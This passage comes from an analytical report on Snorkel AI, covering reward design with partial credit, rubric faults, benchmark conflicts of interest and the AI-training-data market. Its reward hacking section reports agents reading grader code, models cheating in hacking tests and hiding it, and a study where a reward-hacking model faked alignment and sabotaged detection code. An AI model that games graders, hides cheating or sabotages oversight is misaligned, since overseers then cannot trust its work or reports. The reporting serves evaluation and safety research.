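Memo A gets the higher score, even though a tenant who follows it may move out on the wrong date. If training compares only these two memos, the average score is 5.5, so memo A gets +0.5 and memo B gets −0.5, which trains the model to write more memos like A.

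One remedy is to give no points to a memo without the correct notice period, which would reduce memo A's score to zero. Snorkel AI has argued that in some professional tasks, an attempt should meet the hard requirements before it can earn partial credit.

Developers could avoid the problem by giving credit only for complete success, but the model would then learn nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. *Tev* (2026) reports 24 such groups, each with eight attempts. *ProCredit* (2026) illustrates the benefit of partial credit with a phone task that requires changing one alarm and turning off two others. An attempt that makes two of the three changes deserves a better score than one that reads the list of alarms and then reports that the task is complete.

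Snorkel AI's blog post *When Partial Credit Opposes Completion* (October 2026) is about the conflict between rewarding partial progress and getting models to finish a task. It begins by noting that even the strongest models still usually fail the hardest long tasks. On such tasks, most of what a model learns comes from partial credit, so mistakes in how a grader awards it matter more.

*Tev* works out when the conflict can arise. In its scheme, an attempt earns 1 point for finishing, plus up to λ points for progress. A finished attempt therefore gets 1 + λ and an unfinished one at most λ, so no failure can outscore a success. The averages can still favor the wrong model. If one model finishes a share p₁ of its tasks and another finishes a larger share p₂, the first can have the higher average score only if:

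p₂ − p₁ < λ(1 − p₁) ÷ (1 + λ)

Suppose λ is 0.25 and one version of a model finishes 30% of its tasks and gets 90% of the way through the rest, while another finishes 40% but makes no progress on the others. The first averages 0.3 × 1.25 + 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.25, or about 0.53 points, and the second averages 0.4 × 1.25 = 0.50. Training would favor the first version, although it finishes fewer tasks. A small λ limits the damage. At 0.25, the favored version's completion rate can never be more than 20 percentage points below the other's.

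That limit doesn't help when every attempt in a group fails, because partial credit then determines the whole score. *Tev* considers this safe in its own environments only because a program measures exact progress toward the correct final state. It cites an experiment by Wang in which training collapsed when the partial credit didn't fit the task. A rubric for a legal memo can't measure progress that exactly, so Snorkel's professional tasks are probably more vulnerable to this problem than tasks with a checkable end state.

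Partial credit can also change which model looks best. In *Bank-World* (2026), a test of banking work, Claude Opus fully passed the largest share of tasks with several turns of conversation. With partial credit, Gemini's average score on these tasks was slightly higher than Opus's, 0.571 to 0.566, when Opus was also the grader. The differences were too small to establish which model was better.

### Snorkel's classification of rubric faults

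Snorkel's researchers have studied how to find bad rubrics before anyone trains on them. Qi, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *RIFT*, collected 85 rubrics from five public sources, some written by people and some generated automatically. Three experts examined each rubric and revised a list of faults over four rounds, until they found no new ones. In a final check, pairs of experts agreed on 87% of the labels. The table shows how many rubrics had each fault and how well GPT-5.2 detected it, measured by F1 score:

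| Fault | What is wrong | Human-written | Generated | Detection (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective | Vague words such as "good" without a standard | 53% | 87% | 86 |
| Non-atomic | Several requirements in one criterion | 26% | 60% | 64 |
| Ungrounded | Facts to check, but no reference for them | 42% | 47% | 44 |
| Misaligned or rigid | Wrong objective, or needlessly strict | 63% | 20% | 75 |
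| Missing criteria | No criterion for something the task requires | 47% | 37% | 69 |
| Redundant | The same requirement counted twice | 26% | 23% | 64 |
| Low signal | Similar scores for good and bad work | 21% | 40% | 67 |
| Hackable | Easy to score well without better work | 0% | 13% | 0 |

The human-written rubrics were clearer than the generated ones but more often graded the wrong thing or demanded too much. Qi and colleagues conclude that experts should correct automatically generated drafts. Snorkel sells something close to that, so it has an interest in the conclusion. The sample was also small. The percentages fit 19 human-written and 30 generated rubrics. If so, a single human-written rubric changes the percentages for that group by about five points.

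The best detection score was GPT-5.2's 86 for subjective wording, but that fault was so common that a program flagging every rubric would score about 85 on a similar mix. Flagging everything would score only about 54 for misaligned or rigid rubrics, so the 75 there is a real improvement. GPT-5.2 failed completely on hackable rubrics, the fault most relevant to safety, and the best of three other methods scored 40. The researchers also chose each detector's threshold using the same rubrics they tested it on, which tends to inflate the scores.

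A later version of the paper tests detection differently, by inserting known faults into expert-written rubrics. The researchers took 17 measurements of each rubric, such as how relevant its criteria were to the task. A simple statistical model used the measurements to identify the type of fault 75.0% of the time, compared with 56.7% for a language model asked directly and 12.5% for guessing. Each rubric had only one inserted fault, while rubrics in practice often have several that overlap.

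The later version also adds a new fault, giving points to the wrong criteria, as happened with memo A. Of 48 human-written rubrics that the researchers could score, 10 tended to give more points to criteria that a five-member panel considered less necessary. When the points were shuffled without changing the wording, 16 of the 17 measurements did not detect the change, so the researchers developed separate measurements for the points.

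Automatic checks can give bad rubrics high scores. Merging several criteria into one made a rubric worse but raised its average relevance score, because each merged criterion covered more of the task. A model trained to write rubrics with high relevance scores would probably learn to merge criteria.

There is some evidence that these faults affect scoring. On two of the rubric collections, rubrics had an average of 3.66 faults when an AI grader disagreed with people's preferences and 3.15 when it agreed, though the correlation was weak, at 0.16. Other researchers can use the classification outside Snorkel's data, and *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) applies it to medical benchmarks. But nobody will know which faults do the most damage until someone trains models on sound and faulty rubrics and compares what they learn. Qi and colleagues have not done this, but they name it as the next experiment.

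### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high score from a grader without doing the task as intended. *When AI Plays for Points* (Smith, 2026) gives the example of a customer service system that earns points for closing tickets quickly and may learn to close them before solving the customer's problem. The model doesn't need to intend to deceive anyone, because training reinforces whatever scores well.

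More capable models can find less obvious shortcuts. The US standards agency NIST examined records of agents' work on SWE-bench Verified and found that an agent can look up a newer version of the software that already contains the fix. In November 2026 Snorkel AI published a blog post, *Ping or Peek*, about agents that read a grader's code to work out the expected answer. The post's hypothesis is that pressure to finish tasks alone makes agents do this when they should ask the user to clarify an ambiguous request.

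The UK's AI Security Institute measured how often AI models cheated in tests of hacking skills, where they search for a hidden piece of text within set limits. It counted any shortcut that broke the rules or went outside the task as cheating. Across 475 runs per model, the rate ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Some models searched the web for answers, and others attacked systems that weren't the target. The models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked and often didn't mention it in their written reasoning, CyberScoop reported. Developers therefore can't rely on a model to report its own cheating.

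Reward hacking matters for safety partly because people may trust work that only looks finished, and partly because a model might learn a more general lesson from it. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, November 2025) describes an experiment by Anthropic researchers on the second risk. They took a model that had learned to predict text and trained it further on documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as making a program exit with a signal for success before any test could fail. They then used reinforcement learning on coding environments from Anthropic's real training that they knew were vulnerable.

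The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same time, it became misaligned in other ways, acting against its developers' aims although the researchers hadn't trained it to. When they asked about its goals, about half of its responses contained reasoning about pretending to be aligned. When they asked it to help write code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Safety training on ordinary chat conversations made it behave well in chats, but it remained misaligned when working as an agent.

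Preventing the cheating prevented the wider misalignment, and more varied safety training also reduced it. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting reduced misalignment by 75–90%, even though the model still cheated almost every time. The researchers think this worked because the model no longer associated cheating with generally bad behavior. But the instruction doesn't fix the grader, and the model still doesn't learn the skill the task was supposed to teach.

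The experiment shows that faulty environments can cause broad misalignment, but it doesn't show how often they do. The researchers taught the model how to cheat and selected environments where cheating worked. A developer with better environments might not see this effect.

The security startup Gray Swan published newer figures in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), which covers 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The rate was 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. These rates can't be compared with the British ones because the tests and definitions differ.

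They also can't be traced to Snorkel or any other data supplier, because developers buy from several suppliers, make many tasks themselves and don't publish which tasks they used for which model. Developers also use different training methods and safeguards, and rates can vary a lot even within one company, as they do between the two Google models.

### Who can catch these faults

A supplier is best placed to find faults before training starts, because it can ask the expert what a criterion means and change the criterion if needed. But when customers pay for tasks that models fail, the supplier also earns money from broken tasks unless somebody notices.

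The AI developer has a reason to look for errors, since it pays for the computing and depends on the resulting model. It can check a sample of each delivery. If 10 of 500 tasks are faulty, a random sample of 50 has about a 65% chance of including at least one. The developer also sees how its model behaves in training, where the model may make thousands of attempts and find shortcuts that no reviewer thought of. The supplier learns about these shortcuts only if the developer reports them.

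Some safeguards don't require finding every fault. *Intern-S2-Preview* describes restoring the original test files after the agent stops, so that any changes the agent made to them don't count. This prevents one kind of cheating but doesn't help if the original tests are wrong.

Outside auditors, such as NIST and the UK institute, can test finished models without relying on the supplier's or developer's assessment. They can show that a model cheats, but they generally can't identify the training task responsible without access to private data. An auditor with that access could have independent experts solve a sample of purchased tasks, then compare their verdicts with the graders'.

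### Snorkel's safety plans

Snorkel has said little about how it will invest in AI safety. Deutscher, citing Reuters, reports only a general intention to do so, and Snorkel has not published a budget, a research program or a target for reducing faults in its products.

Snorkel AI's most specific related commitment is its Open Benchmarks Grants program, which it expanded from $3 million to $30 million on 7 October 2026, two weeks after announcing the funding round. The program pays for new public tests, searches for weaknesses in existing ones and supports researchers through a fellowship. This could help others find faulty graders, but the program covers public benchmarks, and most of the data Snorkel sells is private. A more direct safety commitment would be to publish how often independent reviewers find faults in the tasks Snorkel delivers.

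## Can Snorkel fairly test the models its data may help to train?

Snorkel also publishes benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI models, and ranks models by their scores. Ratner says the company works with nearly all major AI developers, so it probably ranks many of its customers' models. It sells training data modeled on several benchmarks it helps create. There is no evidence that Snorkel has skewed a ranking, but outsiders can check only part of its testing.

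### Senior SWE-Bench

In July 2026 Snorkel released Senior SWE-Bench, a benchmark for AI programming agents, with researchers from Princeton University and the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Its 100 tasks come from real changes to 12 open-source projects, most of them made by programmers who had contributed to the same project many times. Snorkel published 50 tasks and keeps the other 50 private so that developers can't train models on them.

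The instructions in Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* read like a message from a colleague. One sample on the benchmark's web page has 549 characters, while a sample from an older benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, has 5,888 and specifies function names.

Short instructions leave design choices to the agent, which makes automatic tests harder to write. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026), a talk by project leader Henry Ehrenberg, describes a task that asks agents to extend Harbor, a program for running AI tests, to handle multi-step tasks. The programmer who originally added this feature stored the steps in a folder named "steps". An agent could just as well call it "phases", but a test written in advance might reject that solution.

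For new features, an AI model therefore reads each agent's solution and follows an expert's plan to write tests that fit it. Snorkel checks this process by running it three times on the original programmer's solution, which must always pass, and three times on the unchanged program, which must always fail.

A solution that passes all the tests counts toward the basic solve rate. To count as "tasteful", it must also pass four quality checks, which cover a rubric for the task, unnecessary code, the project's conventions, and quality compared with the original programmer's solution. Two AI models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, grade the last two checks, and Snorkel averages their scores. "Tasteful" is a lower standard than it sounds, because any score above 2 out of 5 is enough, which Ehrenberg compared to a grade above a D.

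METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) estimates that the software's maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests, which is a good reason to look beyond tests.

Claude Opus 5.5 leads the ranking, with a basic solve rate of 61.8% and a tasteful rate of 39.3%. The quality checks can change the order. Gemini 4 Argon has a higher basic rate than Claude Fable 5 (56.4% against 53.7%) but a lower tasteful rate (27.7% against 34.7%). Fable 5 may write better code, or a Claude judge may score code from another Claude model more generously. The judges don't simply pass their own code, since GPT-5.4, one of the judges, drops from a basic rate of 41.1% to a tasteful rate of 16.8%. Snorkel says it calibrated the judges against human reviewers, but the benchmark's page doesn't include a rate of agreement.

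### Claude Fable 5.2 against 5.1

*Fable 5.2 vs Fable 5.1* (Schlosser and Aich, 2026), published on 12 November by two Snorkel employees, compares Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with its predecessor. Each model made five attempts at each task in a separate set of 30 programming tasks written by experts. Schlosser and Aich left out attempts that failed because of errors in the environment or in the connection to the model, then kept the 26 tasks on which each model had at least three valid attempts.

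Fable 5.2 succeeded on a single attempt 71.4% of the time, compared with 53.1% for Fable 5.1. These figures are averages of the success rates on the 26 tasks, so every task counts equally. If every attempt counts equally, Fable 5.2 succeeded in 85 of 121 attempts (70.2%) and Fable 5.1 in 58 of 106 (54.7%).

Twenty-six tasks are a small sample of the work that programmers do. Attempts at the same task also tend to succeed or fail together, so extra attempts add less information than extra tasks would. The published counts suggest that the difference between the models had a standard deviation of roughly 35 to 40 percentage points across tasks. Dividing that by the square root of 26 gives a standard error of about 7 points in the average. Fable 5.2 is probably better, but its true lead on tasks like these could be anywhere from about 4 to 33 points.

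Counting solved tasks gives weaker evidence. Fable 5.2 alone solved five tasks, and Fable 5.1 alone solved two. If either model had been equally likely to be the one that solved each of those seven tasks, a split at least this uneven would happen about 45% of the time.

The exclusions also matter, because they affected the models unequally. The 26 tasks allowed 130 attempts per model, so Schlosser and Aich left out 24 of Fable 5.1's attempts and only 9 of Fable 5.2's. The success rates depend on what would have happened in those attempts:

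| Excluded attempts | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out, as published | 54.7% | 70.2% | 15.5 points |
| All count as failures | 44.6% | 65.4% | 20.8 points |
| All count as successes | 63.1% | 72.3% | 9.2 points |
| Fable 5.1's succeed, Fable 5.2's fail | 63.1% | 65.4% | 2.3 points |

Fable 5.2 stays ahead even in the last, very unlikely case. Fable 5.1 would overtake it only if it also had at least four more successes than Fable 5.2 on the four omitted tasks, where each model made 20 attempts. Leaving out an attempt is reasonable when the testing equipment fails, but Fable 5.1 often lost its work by breaking its own terminal session, which is easy to mistake for an equipment fault. Any such mistake would have made Fable 5.1's published score too high and its gap with Fable 5.2 too small.

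A larger puzzle is that Fable 5.1's score changed between two Snorkel posts about the same set of tasks. The earlier post, *Fable 5.1 on Frontier Coding Tasks*, compared the model with Claude Opus 5 and reported that it succeeded on 61.5% of single attempts. That is 8.4 points higher than its score in the November post, a difference nearly half as large as the improvement credited to Fable 5.2. The earlier comparison covered 27 tasks, and dropping one could have lowered the score only to about 60%, so Snorkel must have counted different tasks or attempts, or scored them differently.

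The reliability finding is stronger. Fable 5.2 passed every valid attempt on 15 of the 26 tasks, while Fable 5.1 did so on only 6, even though Fable 5.1 made fewer attempts and so had fewer chances to fail.

The earlier post also shows that the tasks come from Terminal-Bench+, a dataset that Snorkel sells to AI developers. On its product page, *Terminal-Bench+*, Snorkel advertises the dataset for reinforcement learning as well as testing. If Anthropic trained Fable 5.2 on these tasks or similar ones, part of the improvement could come from that training. There is no public evidence that it did, but Snorkel doesn't say on the page whether it reserves any tasks for its own tests.

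### Open Benchmarks Grants

Snorkel also supports other people's benchmarks. It launched the Open Benchmarks Grants in February 2026 with a $3 million commitment and had received hundreds of applications by July, according to a press release from Snorkel AI (2026). In October it raised the commitment to $30 million.

Under Snorkel AI's *Terms & conditions*, these amounts are the estimated value of non-cash support, which consists of expert-made data, help from Snorkel's researchers and engineers, and credits for partners' services. If Snorkel values the work at its normal prices and usually keeps 40% after direct costs, $30 million of support would cost it $18 million. The terms seem to date from before the October expansion, which added fellowships, so the program may now include some cash.

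Recipients own what they make but must release it under a license that lets anyone use, change and share it. Snorkel asks them to acknowledge its support, or to credit its researchers as co-authors if the researchers did enough of the work.

A six-member steering committee reviews proposals. Snorkel AI's *Open Benchmarks Grants* describes the members' judgment as independent and says the company doesn't direct their decisions. But one member, Christopher Ré, co-founded Snorkel, and another, Frederic Sala, is its chief scientist. Snorkel lists the other four as technical advisers or affiliates on its research page. The committee also gives only "input" on the selection, and Snorkel doesn't say who makes the final choice.

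One project that received support is Continual Learning Bench, which measures whether AI agents improve with experience. In one of its six subject areas, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. It can make up to 15 lookups per question and scores higher if it uses fewer. An agent that remembers how the database works should need fewer lookups over time. The database changes halfway through, so the agent also has to notice that some of what it learned is out of date.

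Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, separate learning from existing ability by running each agent both with and without its memory of earlier questions:

gain = (score with memory − score without) ÷ (highest possible score − score without)

An agent that scores 30 out of 100 without memory and 50 with it has gained 20 of a possible 70 points, or about 29%. The best system in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with just a full record of its earlier work, gained 25.4%. A specialized memory system called ACE cost the most to run and gained only 8.6%.

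Four of the paper's ten authors, including Sala, list Snorkel as an employer or affiliation. The July press release quotes Sala praising the supported projects and describes him as a committee member and university professor, but doesn't mention his job at Snorkel. The benchmark may well have deserved support, but Snorkel has not published a rule requiring committee members to step aside when the committee considers their work.

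### The conflict of interest

Snorkel's catalog, *Datasets and environments that give frontier models domain expertise*, groups its products by the public benchmarks they relate to. Snorkel had a part in many of these:

| Benchmark | Snorkel's part in it | Related product |
|---|---|---|
| Senior SWE-Bench | Led development | Senior SWE-bench+ |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Contributed tasks and helped set their difficulty | Terminal-Bench+ |
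| Terminal-Bench 3.0, also called Frontier-Bench | Contributed, reviewed and gave a grant | Frontier-Bench+ |
| OSWorld 2.0 and Agents' Last Exam | Gave grants | Data for using computers |

An AI developer that scores badly on one of these benchmarks has a reason to buy the matching data, so Snorkel gains when a benchmark is difficult, widely used and focused on skills it sells data for. It could also gain by favoring a large customer's models, although that is riskier because other researchers might notice. Other suppliers have similar conflicts. Mercor, for example, ranks models on its own programming benchmark (*Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead*).

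Snorkel openly uses tests to find models' weaknesses and then makes data to correct them, which is sensible. *Introducing the Snorkel Agentic Coding Benchmark* (Snorkel AI, 2026) explains that conversations with customers shaped the test, that customers can get a much larger dataset, and that Snorkel uses what it learns from benchmarks to tailor custom data. But a higher score after training on such data may mean only that the model has practiced for the test.

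Keeping the exact test questions out of the training data doesn't fully prevent this. In *Synthetic Data and the Rise of Spiky Intelligence*, Thankaraj, Abbas and colleagues trained models on generated data that resembled a benchmark but contained none of its questions, and found that this could inflate scores as much as training on the test itself. The models did much worse on mathematics problems that kept the same structure but had different stories. Snorkel's expert-written tasks may be varied enough to teach more general skills, but the experiment shows why a product modeled on a benchmark needs checking against different work.

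### The case for Snorkel's involvement

Good benchmarks are expensive, and academic teams often can't afford them, as Snorkel argued in *Closing the Evaluation Gap in Agentic AI* (2026). Agents' Last Exam needed more than 300 industry experts to supply and check over 1,500 tasks. A data supplier already has such experts and knows where current models fail.

Publishing the tasks also lets others find mistakes. Terminal-Bench 2.1, another project with a Snorkel grant, corrected 28 tasks. Anyone who distrusts Snorkel's ranking can run the 50 public tasks of Senior SWE-Bench and look at the solutions. This is a strong answer to doubts about the public half of that benchmark, but it doesn't cover the private half or the 30 tasks in the Fable comparison.

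Publishing everything would cause a different problem, since public tasks can end up in training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) cites audits in which, in 23% of its attempts, an agent stated hidden test requirements that nobody had given it, while its predecessor never did.

Splitting Senior SWE-Bench into two halves, one of them public, is a reasonable compromise. Snorkel chose the halves so that current models scored about equally on both. A model that later does much better on the public half might have trained on it. But only a large gap would be informative, because chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 19 points for a model that solves 35% of tasks and tries each one once. The comparison also wouldn't detect training on similar tasks, such as those in Senior SWE-bench+, if it raised both scores together.

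### The FrontierMath precedent

A dispute over FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, shows how a hidden commercial relationship can damage trust in a test. Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024. OpenAI had paid for it, but Epoch's contract prevented it from saying so without OpenAI's permission, and many of the mathematicians who wrote problems didn't know. Epoch disclosed the funding shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model that December, but did not yet say that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions. By 21 January 2025 the dispute had reached the business press, in Meyer's (2025) *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*.

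Epoch AI acknowledged in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned. OpenAI could see all the solutions except those to 50 problems that Epoch was setting aside for independent testing. In a reply to the post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch also disclosed that OpenAI's agreement not to train on the material was only verbal.

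Epoch promised to tell future contributors about funding and access before they took part. It now names OpenAI as a supporter on the benchmark's page and publishes a list of its own funders. It also withheld from OpenAI 20 of the 48 problems in Tier 4, a later and harder set, which made it possible to check whether access gave OpenAI's models an advantage. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems over two runs, including five of the 20 it could not have trained on. That is 25% of the withheld problems and 11% of the others, so there was no sign of an advantage.

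However, disclosure didn't ensure that the problems were correct. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that Epoch fixed errors in 42% of them in June 2026. Most of the problems were private, so few outsiders could have found the errors earlier.

OpenAI commissioned and owned the problems used to test its models. Snorkel's position differs in an important way, because nothing suggests that an AI developer owns Senior SWE-Bench or has seen its private tasks. Snorkel also advertises its part in the benchmarks. But it hasn't said publicly which of the developers it ranks buy its data, or which datasets they bought, and readers need both to judge a score.

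### Which safeguards Snorkel documents

Snorkel documents several protections against errors and cheating in Senior SWE-Bench. Besides the private tasks and repeated checks, its researchers and outside programmers review every task, and it blocks agents from the website that stores the original solutions. Ehrenberg warned that agents can still get around the block by installing a published copy of the software that contains the answer. Snorkel had removed 26 tasks from one score because of reward hacking before it released the benchmark, according to its July press release.

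Snorkel documents much less about any separation between its tests and the data it sells. Its product pages describe checks for faulty tasks and reward hacking, but no rule that keeps benchmark tasks, or close variations of them, out of that data. Snorkel also doesn't describe a separation between the employees who rank models and those who sell data to those models' developers. An independent group could run the private tasks and compare them with Snorkel's training products under a confidentiality agreement, but Snorkel has not announced such an arrangement.

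## Who competes with Snorkel, and how secure is its revenue?

At least five competitors probably take in more than twice as much from customers as Snorkel does. Most of that money seems to come from a small group of AI developers that Snorkel also sells to. In 2025, several of these developers moved to drop Scale AI, then one of the largest suppliers, within weeks of a deal they disliked.

### The main suppliers

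Mercor recruits engineers, lawyers, doctors and other specialists to work for AI developers. Its co-founder, Brendan Foody (2026), says in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that its network has more than five million experts. He was announcing a $750 million round that valued Mercor at $20 billion, twice its October 2025 valuation. Part of the money bought existing shares from employees, so the company received less than $750 million. Mercor has not published the split, according to Riley (2026) in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*.

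Handshake began as a job site for college graduates and now also hires experts to train AI models. micro1 finds and manages contractors for the same purpose. Turing started by matching companies with remote programmers and later moved into coding data. Surge AI, which Edwin Chen founded in 2020, had taken no outside funding by mid-2025 and charged two to five times Scale AI's rates, according to TBPN Digest's *Bootstrapped Surge AI quietly surpassed Scale AI* (2025). Scale sells data and also builds AI applications for businesses and governments.

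| Company | Main products | Valuation | Revenue | Gross or net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snorkel | Finished datasets, rubrics and environments | $3.5 billion (September 2026) | $375 million run rate (September 2026) | Unstated, most likely gross |
| Scale AI | Training data, custom applications | $29 billion (June 2025) | Just under $1 billion in 2025 | Unstated, probably gross |
| Surge AI | Expert-made data | Reportedly raising at about $25 billion (July 2026) | Over $1 billion in 2024 | Unstated, probably gross |
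| Mercor | Experts' work, tests, environments | $20 billion (November 2026) | $2 billion run rate (June 2026) | Gross |
| Handshake | Experts' work, a recruiting site | $3.5 billion (January 2022) | Nearly $1 billion run rate from AI training (April 2026) | Gross |
| micro1 | Experts' work | $500 million (2025) | $1 billion run rate (October 2026) | Unstated, probably gross |
| Turing | Coding data, programmers for hire | $2.2 billion (March 2025) | About $300 million in 2024 | Unstated |

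The valuations for Handshake, micro1 and Turing are too old to compare with Snorkel's. Handshake's dates from before it had an AI-training business.

Mercor's revenue has the best evidence behind it. The Information, a technology news site, saw financial documents showing gross revenue of $614 million for the first half of 2026, up 70% from all of 2025, which implies about $361 million for 2025. Sacra, a firm that estimates private companies' finances, put Mercor's run rate at $760 million at the end of 2025 and $2 billion in June. Smooth growth between those two points would produce about $641 million in six months, close to the documented figure. The run rate therefore looks genuine, but Mercor's revenue for the half was less than a third of $2 billion.

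Experts receive 60–70% of what Mercor bills, leaving the company $600–800 million of the $2 billion, according to The Next Web's *A 23-year-old’s AI startup wants a $20bn valuation*. A rough check supports that range. At $100 an hour, the 2.5 million hours that experts logged in the second quarter would cost $250 million, or about 64% of Mercor's revenue for the quarter if revenue grew smoothly.

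Hornstein and Weinberg attribute Handshake's figure to two unnamed people familiar with its finances. Augment's *Handshake* summarizes their report and adds that the company keeps about $300 million a year after paying contractors and earns about another $150 million from recruiting, though neither number comes from published accounts.

The evidence for micro1 is even weaker. Sacra's *micro1* estimates a run rate of $125 million at the end of 2025, $500 million in August 2026 and $1 billion in October. These are probably gross figures, because companies that supply contractors usually count the customer's whole payment as revenue. If micro1 keeps the same share as Handshake, it would keep about $300 million of the $1 billion.

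Zeff's *AI training startup Mercor eyes $10B+ valuation on $450 million run rate* reports a claim from Mercor's side that Scale and Surge both count gross revenue. The claim fits what is known of their businesses, but it comes from a competitor and isn't proof.

In November, investors valued Mercor at about ten times its June run rate, close to the 9.3 times for Snorkel. Sacra estimates that Mercor's run rate was higher by October, so the true multiple was probably below ten. Snorkel therefore doesn't look cheap next to Mercor, a much larger competitor, unless Snorkel keeps a considerably bigger share of each customer payment.

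Snorkel's 18-fold growth is also less unusual than it sounds. Handshake's AI-training business went from a run rate of $5–10 million to nearly $1 billion in about a year. Demand for this data is clearly enormous, but a newcomer could grow that fast only because AI developers will buy from suppliers with almost no track record. Developers that tried Snorkel in 2025 can therefore switch to another new supplier in 2027.

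Specialist builders of environments are smaller, and one has already agreed to be bought. Deeptune, a New York startup that had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for agents to practice on, raised $43 million in March 2026. In July, Mercor agreed to buy it (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*). Foody had personally invested in Deeptune and told Fortune that a possible purchase was the main reason. Mercor can now sell environments together with experts' tasks, the combination that Ratner presents as Snorkel's advantage over companies that supply only environments.

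### Scale AI after the Meta deal

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale. The deal valued the company at about $29 billion, roughly twice its earlier valuation. The shares carried no voting rights, and Scale planned to pay some of the money to its existing shareholders, according to *Meta Befriends Scale AI*. Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to run Meta's AI work.

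Scale's other large customers competed with Meta. Google, the biggest of them, spent $150 million with Scale in 2024, about 17% of Scale's $870 million in revenue, and had planned to spend $200 million in 2025. After the deal, Google planned to leave and opened talks with other suppliers, according to Verdict, which cites Reuters.

An order for training data reveals a lot about the developer that places it. Anyone who sees an order for 500 tasks about repairing databases can guess that the customer's model is bad at this and that its next model may be better. Developers presumably worried that such information would reach Meta, Scale's new shareholder. Scale denied sharing confidential information with Meta, according to *Micro1, a competitor to Scale AI, raises funds at $500M valuation*.

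OpenAI also left Scale because it needed more specialized data for its more advanced models, according to an OpenAI spokesperson. The spokesperson said that Scale supplied only a small fraction of OpenAI's data and that OpenAI had begun winding down the work before the Meta deal (Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025)). OpenAI has some reason to make the break sound small and long planned, but if its account is right, Scale would have lost some of this business even without Meta's investment.

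About a month after the deal, Scale cut roughly 14% of its workforce. In Business Insider's *Pay cuts, poaching, and pivoting*, contractors on Outlier, Scale's platform for AI-training work, described pay cuts, unpaid onboarding and fewer tasks.

Scale says its total revenue grew in 2025 despite these events. It told Forbes that it took in just under $1 billion, up from $870 million in 2024 (Forbes' *Inside Scale AI’s Business After Meta’s Bombshell $14 Billion Deal* (2026)). In September 2025 Jason Droege, then interim chief executive, said the company had grown every month since the deal and that applications brought in $200–300 million (Axios' *Scale AI's Jason Droege* (2025)). Scale AI's *Scale's next era* reports that the data business did best in the second half of 2025 and "is now profitable", which implies it had been losing money earlier.

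That would be growth of up to 15%, but the 2024 figure is uncertain. A Scale spokesperson had earlier said that 2024 revenue was close to $1 billion, according to CNBC's *Scale AI's life after Meta deal has been rocky* (2025). On that figure, revenue barely changed. If Kourabi and Patel's estimate of more than $1.4 billion for 2024 is right, revenue fell by nearly 30%. The 2025 total also includes more than five months before the deal, and Scale has not published how much of that total came from Meta.

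Even the most favorable of these comparisons is poor for a market in which, by Sacra's estimates, Mercor's run rate grew 22-fold during 2025. Scale's competitors took nearly all of the market's growth, though Scale did not collapse.

Scale has since shifted toward business and government customers. It hired Francis deSouza, previously chief operating officer of Google Cloud, as chief executive from August 2026, and named BP and the Mayo Clinic among its new customers (Scale AI (2026)). The company expects applications to overtake data within 18 months, according to Axios' *Scale AI taps former Google Cloud executive as new CEO* (2026). If applications made up $200–300 million of about $1 billion in revenue in 2025, and data the rest, applications revenue would have to more than double to overtake data, unless the data business shrinks.

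In early December 2026, Scale cut dozens of jobs on the team that supplies the leading AI developers, though a spokesperson said the company was still investing in that business. *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026) lists OpenAI and Google among the team's customers, so either their break with Scale in 2025 was incomplete or some of the work has come back. Scale had about 1,300 full-time employees in mid-2026 and was aiming for more than $1 billion in revenue for the year, which would be little or no growth.

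Snorkel has no comparable owner. Alphabet's startup fund GV is one of more than a dozen investors, and it has backed Snorkel since 2019 without any reported objection from Alphabet's competitors. The Scale case matters more for a possible sale. If an AI developer bought Snorkel, other developers might well leave, and the buyer would lose revenue it had paid for.

The case also shows how easily customers who buy datasets can switch suppliers. A bank that has built its work around Snorkel's software would need months to replace it, but a developer that has received a finished dataset can keep using it and order the next one elsewhere. Switching datasets takes some effort, because a new supplier has to recruit suitable experts and learn what the customer considers good work. But AI developers generally buy from several suppliers at once, so another one usually knows their standards already.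 Snorkel probably won some of Scale's former business this way and could lose it just as easily.

### Dependence on a few buyers

About 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026, or roughly $559 million, came from companies that build large general models, according to documents seen by The Information. All other customers together brought in about $55 million. Mercor has told potential investors that its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, along with newer developers such as Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab.

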